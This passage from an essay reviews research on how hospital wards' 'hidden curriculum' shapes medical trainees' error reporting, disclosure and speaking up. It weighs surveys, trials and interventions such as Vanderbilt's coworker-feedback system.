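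Even a clear difference between year groups would be hard to interpret. Suppose a school introduced a safety course three years ago. Its younger students have taken the course and its oldest have not, so the oldest may score worse even if their own scores never fell. The reverse can also happen if a school cuts the course or recruits a different kind of student. Researchers can rule this out by following the same people, as Madigosky and Oates did.

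Students' confidence can also fall without their standards falling. In the Greek survey by Pappa and colleagues, first-year students were more confident than clinical students that they could keep patients safe, although clinical students knew more about the types and causes of error. Preclinical students rated their safety education 6.6 out of 10, and clinical students rated it 4.1. Some of the first-year students' confidence probably came from not yet having had to keep patients safe, and some clinical students may have discovered how little the course had prepared them.

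### Same hospitals, different classrooms

The two medical schools in the Gaza Strip provided something close to the missing comparison. *Undergraduate medical students' attitudes towards medical errors and patient safety* (Alser, Böttcher and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 338 of the 523 students in their clinical years. Students from both universities trained in local hospitals, largely under the same clinical teachers. Only one university gave structured patient safety teaching, in the fourth year, which included a module on how people and organisations can learn from errors. If training on the ward simply cancelled out what students learned in class, the two groups should have ended up with the same views.

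The two groups' overall scores were 4.7 and 4.8 out of 7, and they didn't differ significantly on seven of the ten topics, including teamwork and the duty to disclose. They differed on the three topics most closely connected with error. The taught students were more inclined to see errors as inevitable (5.1 against 4.9), less inclined to attribute them to incompetence, and more confident about reporting them.

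Alser and colleagues think the similarities between the groups show the power of the hidden curriculum and the differences show that teaching can counter it. The second inference is stronger. Two groups of students from the same small territory might well have agreed about teamwork before either entered a hospital, and the course may have spent little time on the other topics. A difference on the subject that only one group had studied is harder to explain by the ward they shared.

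The size of the difference in reporting confidence is uncertain. The paper gives averages of 4.5 for the untaught students and 5.1 for the taught ones, but 4.3 for everyone together. An overall average can't be lower than both group averages, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The difference was also only just significant, and the other two differences were 0.2 points each. The universities may also have admitted different kinds of students.

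These are opinions, and the hospitals had no incident reporting system through which students could act on them, so "reporting" meant something closer to telling a supervisor. Of the 130 students who had seen a colleague make an error, 37 (28%) had told a supervisor, as had 24 of the 38 who admitted making an error themselves. Alser and colleagues give these figures for both universities combined, so the study can't show whether the taught students told their supervisors more often.

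### Measuring teaching against example

Martinez, Hickson and colleagues (2014) compared the influence of teaching and role models in the same group of trainees in *Role-Modeling and Medical Error Disclosure*. They sent questionnaires to students at seven American medical schools and residents at two academic medical centres, and 884 of the 1,622 replied. The trainees described their training in how to respond to errors, how often they had seen seniors handle errors well or badly, and their attitudes to disclosing errors. The researchers then used regression to estimate the influence of each factor while holding the others constant.

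Training had a standardised effect of 0.32 on attitudes, meaning the effect is expressed in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people differ from the average. Among trainees who were otherwise alike, those with one standard deviation more training had attitudes 0.32 of a standard deviation more favourable to disclosure. On a bell-shaped distribution, a difference of 0.32 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile.

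Positive role models had an effect of 0.26, enough to move the same person to about the 60th percentile. Negative role models had an effect of −0.26, which would move the person down to about the 40th. A trainee who was one standard deviation above average in both teaching and exposure to negative role models would come out at 0.32 − 0.26 = 0.06, barely above the middle. In this survey, negative role models could cancel most of the benefit of training.

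The comparison is less exact than it looks, because a standard deviation of training isn't equivalent to a standard deviation of bad examples. If most trainees had attended one short lecture, a standard deviation of training might be only an extra hour or two, which a school could easily add. Reducing bad examples by a standard deviation might take years. Trainees who already cared about honesty may also have paid more attention to their training and remembered more of it, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

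Martinez and colleagues also asked what trainees had done after a harmful error. Those who had seen more bad examples were more likely to have been less than open about it (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.64). If 20% of trainees would otherwise have been less than open, this odds ratio would raise the share to about 26% (22% to 29% across the interval). The difference is modest for any one trainee, but it concerns errors that harmed someone. Part of it could arise because people who have hidden an error like to remember their seniors doing the same.

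Attitudes and conduct can differ because it is easier to agree with a statement on a questionnaire than to act on it. A student can agree, alone and with nothing at stake, that patients should hear about errors. To act on that belief, the student has to recognise an error, find a moment to mention it, know what to say and face the attending's reaction. A course can strengthen the belief, but seniors largely determine what happens when somebody acts on it. Snow's nursing students believed firmly in hand washing and still followed their mentors' habits. What students learn in class may therefore survive on the ward as an opinion but have little influence on what they do.

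### Can a course teach people to speak up?

If students already believe the right things, a course might do better to have them practise speaking up. A systematic review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) found 14 attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up in health care, most of them courses. The results were mixed, and few studies used an objective measure. An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, includes two studies in which interns and residents spoke up more after training, and three with the weaker result that more people felt able to speak up.

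*Excuse me* (O'Connor, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) describes 90-minute training sessions for 110 interns in Galway, Ireland. The sessions included films of four attendings describing situations they had handled badly as interns, and taught phrases that aircrews use to challenge a captain. The interns liked the training. Among the 45 who took a knowledge test before and after, the average score rose from 44% to 64%. The evidence on attitudes was weaker. Interns who answered the attitude questions after the training were keener on speaking up to seniors than those who answered only before it, but not significantly keener than a control group who had never attended. The 46 who answered both times showed no clear change.

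Their behaviour didn't improve either, but the test had little to do with challenging a senior. O'Connor and colleagues wanted to know whether the training would carry over to other difficult conversations, so the interns had to tell an actor playing a patient that a surgeon had started a hernia operation on the wrong side, or tell an actor playing a daughter that her father had died. The training apparently didn't carry over, but an intern who broke the news of a death badly could still have learned to question a surgeon.

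Two other experiments, both on anaesthesia teams, tested speaking up directly. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught residents techniques for challenging colleagues and found that they spoke up more in simulated operations. Raemer and colleagues tried a similar approach with 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions and found no effect. Their 50-minute workshop covered why to speak up and how to phrase a challenge, and included some role play. Thirty-five took it before a simulated operation and 36 afterwards.

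*Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, Mass General Brigham's public record of the trial, describes a simulated operation in which the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone at a bad moment, and a fellow anaesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in the patient's bloodstream. The workshop made no significant difference to how participants responded to any of these problems. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only a quarter of participants challenged their colleague over the wrong treatment, even though the colleague was their equal and the mistake could have killed a real patient.

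A trial this small could have missed a useful improvement. By a rough calculation, if a quarter of the untaught group spoke up, the researchers could expect to detect a difference only if nearly 60% of the workshop group did. The result rules out a very large effect, like the one an encouraging surgeon had on students in the trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues.

### Why the trials disagree

One obvious difference between Pian-Smith's residents and Raemer's anaesthesiologists is experience. Residents are still learning how to behave in an operating room and expect teachers to correct them, while someone with years of practice has settled habits and long relationships with colleagues. Raemer's participants said they were held back by respect for the other person's experience, the reaction they expected and uncertainty about whether there was a problem. Some said that knowing the other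 person made it harder to speak up, and others that it made it easier. Fifty minutes of teaching could do little about any of this, except perhaps give people wording to use, which some did find helpful.

Besides experience, another difference is advance warning. Pian-Smith and colleagues told their participants that they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and were surprised that the scores weren't higher as a result. Someone who knows that a challenge is coming has already solved part of the problem, which is recognising when to speak up, but nobody gets such a warning on a ward.

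Repeated practice seems more promising than a single session. In *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019), 22 beginners spent a week in a simulator. The researchers randomly gave half of them an extra lesson on speaking up, and observers who didn't know who had taken it scored everyone in four simulated cases. Both groups got better at speaking up during the week, and the lesson made no detectable difference. It did affect how assertive the trainees said they were. At a later follow-up, those who had taken the lesson still described themselves as more assertive than at the start, while the others had returned almost to where they began.

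The surveys show the same division between attitudes and conduct. Practice was associated with a change in behaviour, and the lesson with a longer-lasting change in attitude. With 11 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of the lesson on behaviour. Everyone practised, so some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to the simulator. Coyle and colleagues, whose study O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, found a hint of the same benefit from repetition. Their teaching on reporting made no overall difference, but doctors who attended more of the conferences improved more, though they may have been more motivated to begin with.

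It is still uncertain whether any of this carries over from a simulator to a ward. Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, tried virtual reality with final-year nursing students in Korea. Twenty-eight students worked through ten cases in headsets, including one in which staff had marked the wrong side of a patient for surgery. Another 28, at a different university, discussed similar cases in groups of four. Each programme was a single session of two and a half hours. Afterwards, both groups rated themselves higher on speaking up, with no significant difference between them, and the discussion group gained more confidence in clinical decisions. The study had no untrained group, and the students answered the second questionnaire straight after the session, when they knew which answers the teachers hoped for.

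Participants' behaviour in the virtual reality cases was less impressive than their descriptions of themselves. Depending on the case, between 11% and 57% of them spoke up adequately. In one case 86% said nothing, even though the programme was designed to get them to speak up and there was no real attending to offend. Many had probably failed to notice the danger or didn't know enough to be sure of it. Some admitted that in a real situation they might have hesitated and kept quiet.

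All these trials measured behaviour in a simulation or relied on people's own reports. Participants don't need a reference from a simulated surgeon or have to work with them again the next week, so even good results may overstate what a course can achieve in a hospital. A course's effect may also depend on what happens when a student first tries the lesson at work, and none of the trials followed anyone that far.

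### When the ward teaches the same lesson

In Toronto, formal teaching and hospital culture changed in the same direction. *Learning Through Experience* compares how well different groups of residents there told an actor playing a patient about an error. The 2005 group scored an average of 3.5 out of 5, and later groups averaged 4.4 and 4.1 in 2012 and 2013. Some of the later residents faced a harder case than the 2005 group, so an easier test can't explain the improvement. However, the actors gave the scores, and some of the actors were new, so they may have marked more generously.

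Neither the university's new three-hour workshop nor any earlier training predicted how well a resident did; only the year of the test did. Training could still explain the difference between years, because it had become more common. Half of the 2005 residents had received formal teaching on disclosure, compared with 88% in 2012 and 94% in 2013. The result doesn't prove that the teaching was useless, because so few of the later residents had gone without it that the researchers had little to compare.

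Other things had changed between 2005 and 2012. Canada had published national guidelines on disclosure in 2008, and the hospitals had turned these into their own policies. The researchers interviewed nine residents who had taken the workshop, and several of them described attendings who talked through the disclosure conversation with them beforehand and offered to come along. They said the workshop gave them a framework and watching others on the ward showed them how to use it. One said of disclosure, "It's just what you do". But a paediatrics resident had worked with attendings who took disclosure less seriously than others did, and still thought patients should hear about errors.

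## Is "hidden curriculum" an explanation or only a label?

Hospital culture seems to have strengthened a safety lesson in Toronto, but it may weaken the same lesson elsewhere. Blaming "the hidden curriculum" for a trainee's silence therefore explains little until someone specifies what the ward taught and how. The claim that residents hide near misses because of the hidden curriculum would fit almost any hospital where residents hide them. A researcher could check, and possibly disprove, a more specific claim, such as that residents hide near misses because they saw a colleague humiliated for reporting one.

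### Four meanings and no general measure

Carlton Lawrence and colleagues examined how authors use the term in a review published online in 2017. They searched nine databases and kept 197 articles about training medical students. Of these, 43% were qualitative studies, mostly interviews and focus groups, and 36% were opinion pieces. Only 12 articles (6%) were purely quantitative. Interviews are a good way to discover how working on a ward might teach trainees to stay silent, but they can't show how often this happens or whether trainees would behave differently if the teaching stopped.

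Of the 109 empirical studies, 70% came from the United States, Canada or Grenada (which the reviewers counted as Central America). Two came from Africa and none from South America. The reviewers left out non-English articles, which probably explains some of the imbalance.

The articles also used the term in four overlapping ways. In 42% of them it meant the influence of an institution's structure and culture, and in 29% it meant what students pick up from the people around them. Another 20% used it for anything students learn outside the official courses, and 10% for lessons that nobody intends to teach. A fifth of the articles gave no definition. If two papers both report a powerful hidden curriculum, one may therefore be describing a grading policy and the other a surgeon's jokes, and nobody can combine their findings.

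Lawrence and colleagues found no general measure of the hidden curriculum. The two most used questionnaires cover only patient-centredness, roughly whether doctors treat patients as people with views of their own. One is the Communication, Curriculum, and Culture (C3) survey. *Cross-cultural comparison of the patient-centeredness of the hidden curriculum* describes it as an easier alternative to time-consuming direct observation of wards. Students report their experiences in the survey, but their answers can't show whether a ward teaches people to hide errors.

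C3 is hard to interpret even on its own subject. In *Does clinical training period support patient-centeredness perceptions of medical students?*, scores fell during clinical training because students reported more bad examples. The researchers pointed out that this would happen even if doctors behaved no worse, since students see more the longer they stay. For example, if a student has a 10% chance each month of hearing a doctor mock a patient, they have a 72% chance of hearing it at least once in a year.

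The researchers still concluded that the hidden curriculum was working against patient-centredness. They added that if the scores had not changed, they would have suspected that students had adopted some of the bad behaviour and no longer noticed it. Either result would have counted as evidence of a harmful hidden curriculum, so the scores could not really test the idea.

### Should medicine retire the term?

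In 2014 MacLeod asked whether medical educators should give up the term. MacLeod objected that it lumps together problems that have little in common. Writers have blamed the hidden curriculum for putting students off surgery, for inappropriate phone use and for bias in admissions, and a school would need a separate plan to fix each. MacLeod also objected that many of the practices are no longer hidden, since everyone in medicine can recognise them. Calling them hidden may even help people avoid responsibility. People can ask a dean why the grading form has no line for raising safety concerns, but it is less obvious who should answer for something hidden. MacLeod thought educators had become very good at identifying such problems and should now work on solving them.

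In *A Rose by Other Names*, Hafferty and Martimianakis (2018) replied to MacLeod and Lawrence. They accepted MacLeod's main points and agreed that researchers should define their terms, but didn't want to restrict the vocabulary. Hafferty had by then collected 29 names for the parts of training that are not formal, and the two thought this variety helped researchers notice different things. They were encouraged that only a fifth of the articles had failed to define the term, because they had expected more.

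They also wanted to include studies that never mention a hidden curriculum. Their example was a national survey by Campbell and colleagues, in which doctors generally agreed with professional norms but did not always report following them. Including such studies makes causes even harder to identify, because Campbell's doctors may have learned from seniors to ignore the norms, or they may have been tired, forgetful or afraid of a lawsuit. If every gap between what doctors profess and what they do counts as hidden curriculum, the term describes the gap and can't also explain it.

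Hafferty and Martimianakis argue more convincingly that medicine has misapplied the idea. Martimianakis led an earlier review of 200 articles and found writers preoccupied with the moral decline of doctors who teach. Most of the proposed reforms aimed to correct the behaviour of individual students and teachers, and few authors asked how hospitals' structure or finances might encourage that behaviour. Hafferty and Martimianakis give doctors' pay as an example of something educators rarely examine. This is a good reason to keep the term as a reminder to look at budgets and grading forms, although educators can't infer from the term what they will find there.

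### Does the literature count only the harm?

Lawrence and colleagues found that authors usually treat the hidden curriculum as harmful. Some use the term only for lessons that conflict with medicine's ideals. The hidden curriculum then always undermines classroom teaching by definition, and no study could show otherwise.

Two reviews have since looked for benefits. *The Positive Influence of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Meyer, Archer and Smit, 2025) found 23 articles that described benefits. In one, students whom doctors had treated with compassion later treated patients and families the same way. *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Parra Larrotta, Hernández Rincón and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 articles, of which 27 reported at least one benefit and 17 at least one harm.

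These counts refute the complaint that nobody writes about good lessons, but they don't show that good lessons outnumber bad ones. An article that mentions one mentor's kindness counts as much as an article about widespread bullying, and Parra Larrotta and colleagues excluded quantitative research. It can also be hard to decide what a benefit is. Meyer and colleagues count it as a benefit when trainees learn from conflicting messages which behaviour to avoid, so one review might list a doctor's lie to a patient as a harm and another might list it as a benefit. They also include a sense of "unwavering duty", which patients would value, but not if it led a resident to come to work with a fever.

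For safety, it would be more useful to know how often trainees see a senior report an error and how often they see an error ignored. Without those figures, we can't infer what the ward taught from a trainee's silence, which may have other causes.

### Slow forms and unanswered reports

*Do specialty registrars change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards reporting incidents* found no incident reports from registrars who had taken a patient safety course. The researchers thought it unlikely that nothing had gone wrong. They had not asked the registrars about barriers to reporting, but earlier publications suggested many, including lack of time, complicated systems, forgetfulness, risk to a career and no encouragement from senior staff. Choosing between these explanations requires working out what else each one predicts.

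If trainees have learned from seniors that doctors don't report errors, they will probably keep not reporting them for some time, even after the hospital makes the form quick and replies to reports. If they just find reporting slow and pointless, they will probably start once the hospital fixes those problems, whatever their seniors do.

*Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department that gave its doctors their own reporting tool. Doctors reported 81 incidents in 2009 and 561 in 2012. This sevenfold rise suggests that any norm against reporting was weak or easy to change. But the tool was part of a larger quality programme, and the department believed its culture had changed as well. Reporting also rose at two Australian hospitals, according to *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution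 of incidents*, but they introduced training, new ways to report and better feedback together, so it is impossible to tell which worked.

*Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* provides the most useful comparison. More than three quarters of the residents had experienced a safety incident in the past year, and fewer than half had filed a report. Those who had not reported knew less about the reporting system and more often said that they had not seen senior doctors report. Those who had reported complained more about the time it took and the lack of feedback or improvement.

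So the example of seniors may affect whether residents start reporting, and the response they get may affect whether they continue. Part of this difference was inevitable, because people who have never filed a report can't complain that nobody answered theirs. Seniors and juniors may also be reacting to the same bad system. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77% of health professionals had filed no report in a year, and about three in ten blamed the lack of feedback or the long, complex forms. A trainee in such a hospital might seem to be copying a senior when both have given up on the form.

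A junior doctor in *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African hospitals, said that mostly senior doctors attend the meetings about reported cases, so juniors fill in the form and don't find out whether it did any good. That lack of feedback could explain why juniors stay silent. It competes with the narrower claim that seniors teach silence by remark and example, but not with the hidden curriculum in Hafferty's sense, which includes unanswered reports. A hospital can answer its reports without first changing how its senior doctors behave.

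### Fear of the law

Fear of lawsuits should make people careful about what they write down and tell patients, but it should matter less when they talk to colleagues. The fear should be strongest when a patient has suffered serious harm and weaker where the law protects people who report.

For *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, Nacu, Constantin and Rogozea (2026) asked six nurses and six doctors at a Romanian public hospital to each describe a recent safety episode. Staff formally reported one of the 12 episodes and partly documented another through security. The other ten never entered an official reporting system, although staff often discussed them and made a local rule to prevent a repeat.

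The staff's notes fit the legal explanation well. After someone switched the labels on patients' samples, a nurse recorded an "identification nonconformity" and a repeat collection, but not who had switched them. An anaesthetist left an ampoule mix-up out of the record. When a near miss delayed treatment, staff commonly told patients that they were rechecking something "for safety". Many feared that a court might treat an open acknowledgement of error as an admission.

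The pattern of reporting fits less well. Staff thought a formal report most likely when harm, a family conflict or a possible complaint made an episode impossible to overlook, which is also when a lawsuit is most likely. Near misses went unreported. Staff said this was also because they almost never got feedback. One nurse called the form a "black box" that disappeared after it reached the chief.

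Romania already promotes anonymised, non-accusatory reporting through a national register, so either people don't trust the protection or the law isn't their main concern. The anaesthetist described leaving out near misses as "the culture", and a young doctor could learn that habit from colleagues without thinking about a court. The study included 12 people from one hospital, only one of them a resident, so it can show how legal fear might work but not how common it is among trainees.

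Larger surveys confirm that fear of legal action is common. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 59% of 211 staff worried about legal action, while 34% said the form took too long and 34% never got feedback. These figures show how common each concern is, but the most common one may not be what stops staff from reporting. In Japan, most incidents reported to hospitals' voluntary systems are minor and carry little risk of a lawsuit, according to *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*. Fear of lawsuits could produce this pattern by discouraging reports of serious incidents, but minor incidents also happen more often, which could produce the same pattern.

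Legal risk is a poor explanation for why students stay silent in front of a senior. Very few of the Melbourne students would have reminded a consultant to wash his hands, though nobody gets sued for doing that.

### Workload and reasonable doubt

If workload explains why people stay silent, the same person should report less on a busy shift than on a quiet one, and should skip a long form more often than a brief remark. Workload probably accounts for some missing reports, since 31% of respondents in the oncology survey said they forgot to report when they were busy. It accounts for much less of the failure to speak up in conversation, because a warning takes seconds. In the simulated operation, the surgeon's script changed how often students spoke up, even though it gave them no extra work.

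A junior's reasonable doubt should matter most when the danger is unclear, and it should shrink with experience. In *Putting patients first*, Kupkovicova, Madarasova Geckova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 hospital staff in Slovakia, who said that a high risk to the patient moved them to act. One early-career doctor hesitated over milder concerns and wondered whether they were worth anyone's energy. This hesitation is partly good judgment. But a senior doctor also described weighing the personal risk, which is unrelated to doubt about the patient.

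The Romanian staff found it easier to question a dose or a patient's identity than to complain about broken equipment or understaffing. A written rule removes doubt and makes the challenge less personal, so both explanations fit their readiness to question a dose. Doubt does not explain their silence about understaffing, because they knew about the shortage and had come to treat it as normal. Doubt explains more when trainees fail to recognise a danger, as many of the Korean nursing students apparently did in virtual reality.

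### What surveys get wrong

Some of the ward's apparent effect may come from how researchers ask about it. If so, that part should change with the questionnaire and disappear when researchers observe what trainees do.

The first prediction is partly true. *Patient Safety in the Eyes of Aspiring Healthcare Professionals* covers 31 surveys of students and young professionals. The surveys used different questionnaires, and some used the same questionnaire with different scales. Among those that used less common questionnaires, four found very positive attitudes to disclosing errors and four found more negative ones. The surveys also differed in country and course, so question wording may not fully explain the split. Small samples add to the uncertainty. For *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024) approached 116 surgeons and residents and got 39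 replies, 15 of them from residents. Those who didn't answer the emailed survey may well be less likely to report incidents too.

The second prediction fails for the influence of seniors, which researchers have observed directly. Hidden observers saw trainees wash their hands less when they were with an attending who didn't wash, and researchers watched students obey or question a surgeon. Survey artefacts are a more serious problem for the claim that trainees' attitudes worsen over years on the wards, because that claim rests mostly on questionnaires.

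### A study that could tell them apart

The Gaza comparison varied the classroom teaching and kept the hospitals much the same. A better test of the ward's influence would keep the teaching the same and follow the same students through wards with different safety cultures.

Researchers would first measure each ward's culture without relying on the students, for example by surveying the permanent staff and secretly observing what seniors do about errors. They would also record workload and how quickly reports get an answer. They would teach every student to use the reporting form and randomise the order in which students visited the wards. To measure students' behaviour, they could occasionally have an actor pose as a patient whose wristband didn't match the chart. The nurse in charge would know, so that nobody treated the actor, and the researchers would record whether the student told anyone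 or filed a report.

Researchers would learn most from students who moved from a ward where people hide errors to one where people discuss them. They could compare these students, once on the new ward, with students who arrived there at the same time from another ward where people discuss errors.

| Explanation | What students from a closed ward should do on an open one |
|---|---|
| Learned norm | Stay quieter for a while than students from an open ward |
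| Slow or pointless reporting | File as often as the others once they see that reports get answers |
| Legal fear | Tell colleagues, but avoid putting the error in writing |
| Workload | File less on busy shifts, whichever ward they came from |
| Reasonable doubt | Speak up about clear dangers and hesitate over unclear ones, like the others |
| Survey artefact | Answer questionnaires differently but behave like the others |

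Suppose students from open wards reported 40% of the mismatched wristbands and students from closed wards reported 25%. Both groups would now have the same seniors, forms and workload, so they would have brought the 15-point gap with them. The norm would be real but short-lived if the gap closed within a week, whereas a gap that lasted through several more wards would mean the first ward had taught them something durable.

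The researchers could also give a random half of the wards a one-minute form and a guaranteed reply, much as Nacu and colleagues recommend for hospitals with little money. If reports rose equally on open and closed wards, slow and pointless reporting would better explain much of the silence. The study would need dozens of wards, because students on the same ward share the same seniors, so 200 students on four wards would provide only four examples of a ward's culture.

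## What has been tried to change what the ward teaches?

Schools and hospitals have already tried several ways to change what wards teach. Some prepare students or set them a task, while others try to change how senior staff behave or how the hospital responds to errors. *Patient Safety and the Hidden Curriculum*, a joint statement from Canada's Royal College and the Canadian Patient Safety Institute, lists influences that can have a lifelong effect on a trainee, including a disruptive physician, a disinterested leader and the organisation's response to error. Students control none of these, but reform often starts with them because schools already control the timetable.

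### Preparing students for the ward

*Harnessing the hidden curriculum* (2014) proposes a method for helping students resist bad habits they see in their supervisors. Its four steps are priming, noticing, processing and choosing. Suppose again that a student sees a patient receive a double dose of a blood pressure drug, and the resident says that reporting it would only upset people.

Priming happens before the clerkship, when a teacher warns students that they will hear remarks like this one and asks what might make them go along, such as a grade or the wish to be liked. Noticing happens in the corridor, when the student realises that she is about to drop the matter because the resident will help assess her, not because she thinks he is right. Processing comes later that week, when she describes the incident to a small group and they work out what happened and why she said nothing. Finally,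 she chooses what to do, such as asking the resident to file the report with her or raising the matter with the clerkship director.

The four-step method is based on the idea that people copy their seniors partly without thinking, so a student who sees the pressure coming can make a decision instead. This is plausible, and the students who objected to unconsented pelvic examinations did something similar when they took the problem to their discussion group and agreed on a rule. But the method was proposed from earlier literature, without a test of whether students who learn it behave differently.

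Studies of reflection tend to measure how well students reflect rather than how they act afterwards. In *Learning from errors*, Tully, Murphy and colleagues assessed final-year students' reflections on real incidents over five years. A student could write a perceptive account of one incident and still keep quiet during the next. As recently as 2025, Farooq, Rahma and colleagues wrote in *Transforming Professionalism Education in Clerkships* that ways to counteract the hidden curriculum in clerkships "remain underexplored".

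The method could also backfire. Many preclinical students in Thessaloniki already expected a culture of blame, and a teacher who warns them about it may reinforce the idea that it is wise to stay silent. Even if priming works, students still have to challenge someone who will assess them. Courses that teach students what to say in that situation have had mixed results.

### Reporting as coursework

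Some trainees have simply never filed a report, and a lecture doesn't necessarily fix that. *Incident reporting among physicians-in-training in Japan* covers 6,164 residents, of whom 5,376 (87%) had attended a patient safety lecture at their hospital. Yet 3,864 (63%) did not know how to submit an incident report. (The paper gives 78% and 56%, apparently because it divides these counts by everyone who sat the accompanying examination, including those who skipped the survey.)

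Mohsin and colleagues (2019) had students at Wayne State University in Michigan practise analysing medical errors. In the 2015–16 academic year, every student on the eight-week internal medicine clerkship attended a four-hour workshop, which included analysing an episode of *Grey's Anatomy* in which a series of errors kills a patient. Each student then had to write up an error they had seen on the ward, explain what contributed to it and suggest how to prevent it. The clerkship director read the reports and replied to each student by email.

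All 282 students filed a report. Doctors trained in patient safety checked the 278 complete ones and found that all but five described a genuine near miss or adverse event. Students can evidently recognise errors when they have to look for them, although uncertainty about what counts as an error was the most common reason for silence at Yale. They were worse at suggesting remedies. The reviewers rated 62% of the suggestions as weak, such as telling the resident to be more careful, and only seven (2.5%) as strong, such as standardising a procedure.

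The 282 reports were compulsory and went to a course website, so they are weak evidence of what students would do by choice. Formal reports to the hospital are a better test, because students could choose whether to file them and the hospital could use them to fix a hazard. Before the workshop, 24 of 280 students (8.5%) had ever filed one. At the end of the year, 18% of the 243 who answered a follow-up survey said they had.

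Mohsin and colleagues describe this as more than a doubling, but the second question covered more time. Students took the clerkship in different blocks across the year, so when they answered the first question, some had been on the wards for only a few weeks and others for most of the year. On average, they were probably about halfway through the year. If the workshop had no effect and students kept filing their first reports at a steady rate, the share who had filed one would still have risen from 8.5% at the halfway point to about 17% by the end.

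The workshop may still have helped, especially since students who took it late had little time left to use what they learned. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group of students who didn't take the workshop but answered the same questions at the same times. Comparing the two groups would also account for other changes during the year, such as hospitals encouraging residents to report more.

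The school now also asks students to report the same error to the hospital, and gives them instructions for each site. This is a better exercise because students use the real form. But they may pick a harmless error that embarrasses nobody, and if the hospital never replies, they may learn from their first formal report that reporting is pointless.

### Handling errors alongside a senior

Telling a patient about an error usually involves the attending, who can help the resident prepare, sit in on the conversation and comment afterwards. In *Characterizing Resident Preferences for Faculty Involvement and Support in Disclosing Medical Errors*, Singh, Wong and Stroud (2018) asked residents in Toronto how they would want attendings to be involved. More than 90% of the 192 who replied wanted to take part in telling the patient, whatever the error. For the most severe errors, 61% wanted the attending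 to lead, while 47% were comfortable disclosing minor errors without direct supervision. For support afterwards, they valued feedback most.

These are the preferences of the 36% of residents who replied, most of whom had already had training in disclosure. Still, the survey shows that reluctant residents are probably not the main obstacle in Toronto. But the arrangement depends on the attending, who is the person best placed to teach honesty. If he tells a family that "complications happen" while the resident sits beside him, the resident learns to be evasive.

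Debriefing after errors also relies on example. *Psychological Safety Competency Training During the Clinical Internship* describes "Mistake of the Week", a regular meeting at which staff volunteer their own errors and near misses. The meeting needs a fixed time, clear rules, trust, no fear of punishment and people willing to set an example. If a respected attending goes first, trainees see that someone can admit a mistake and keep their reputation, but if only the interns speak up, they learn that admitting a mistake harms it.

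Research on supporting staff after safety incidents has mostly examined whether it makes them feel better. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 quantitative studies published since 2021, 40 of which measured distress or recovery. Staff generally did better where leaders and organisations responded supportively and did not punish people, though most of the studies measured staff at a single point in time and couldn't establish cause. Only one study looked at disclosure, and none tracked whether staff later reported incidents or spoke up. Comforting a distressed resident is worthwhile anyway, but its effect on later error reporting is unknown.

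### A cup of coffee with the surgeon

Some seniors will not volunteer for any of this. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Gerald Hickson and his colleagues built a system for responding to doctors whose behaviour worries their coworkers. *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors* (Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues, 2016) describes a surgeon whose team reminded him to change his gown and gloves partway through an operation, as the department had agreed. He said it wasn't necessary and carried on, and a nurse reported him.

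A trained colleague, known as a messenger, met the surgeon privately within a day. The surgeon said the evidence for changing gloves was inconclusive. The messenger accepted that the evidence varied, but reminded him that the department had agreed on the whole set of precautions, and asked him to think again. Staff call this a "cup of coffee" conversation, and it carries no penalty. A third report within three years leads to a meeting where the doctor sees how he compares with his peers. If reports continue, his superiors write a plan for him to follow, and discipline is the last resort. Allegations of unlawful or outrageous conduct go straight to a formal investigation.

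The graded approach makes sense because a few doctors draw a large share of the complaints, and a lecture on respect given to everyone would mostly reach people who didn't need it. Over three years, 85% of Vanderbilt's doctors had no reports, while about 3% accounted for 42% of reports about doctors.

The best-known result is that 12 of 17 doctors (71%) had no further reports in the year after the comparison meeting, but there was no control group. The doctors had qualified for the meeting with at least three reports in three years, or about one a year. If reports arrived at random at that rate, 37% of them would have none in a given year. But hospitals that pick doctors after a bad spell will tend to overestimate their usual rate. If these doctors usually received one report every two years, 61% of them, or about ten of the 17, would have had a clear year even without the meeting.

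The same problem affects results from Vanderbilt's older system, which uses patient complaints. The system generally identifies the 3% to 8% of a medical group at highest risk, according to AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency. Doub, Hickson and Casey (2024) reported that 90% of 42 such clinicians in an orthopaedic practice improved after feedback, and that malpractice claims against them fell by 87%, but some improvement was likely even without feedback. William Cooper, who directs the Vanderbilt centre, told HealthManagement (2017) that an early randomised trial had also shown benefits, but the interview gives no separate figures for the treated and untreated doctors.

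The system can fail at several points. In its first months of tracking, messengers did not pass on 11 of 70 reports, sometimes because they thought the complaint too petty or too vague. Some doctors who received feedback blamed other people or tried to guess who had reported them. The privacy is also a drawback for trainees, because a resident who watched the surgeon refuse to change his gloves won't know that anyone later objected unless the surgeon changes them next time.

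An Australian programme called Ethos extended the Vanderbilt model to all hospital staff, taught them to speak up and let them send each other praise as well as criticism. Westbrook, Urwin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours*, surveyed staff at five hospitals before the programme and about three years into it. The share who experienced incivility or bullying at least weekly fell from 41.7% to 35.5%.

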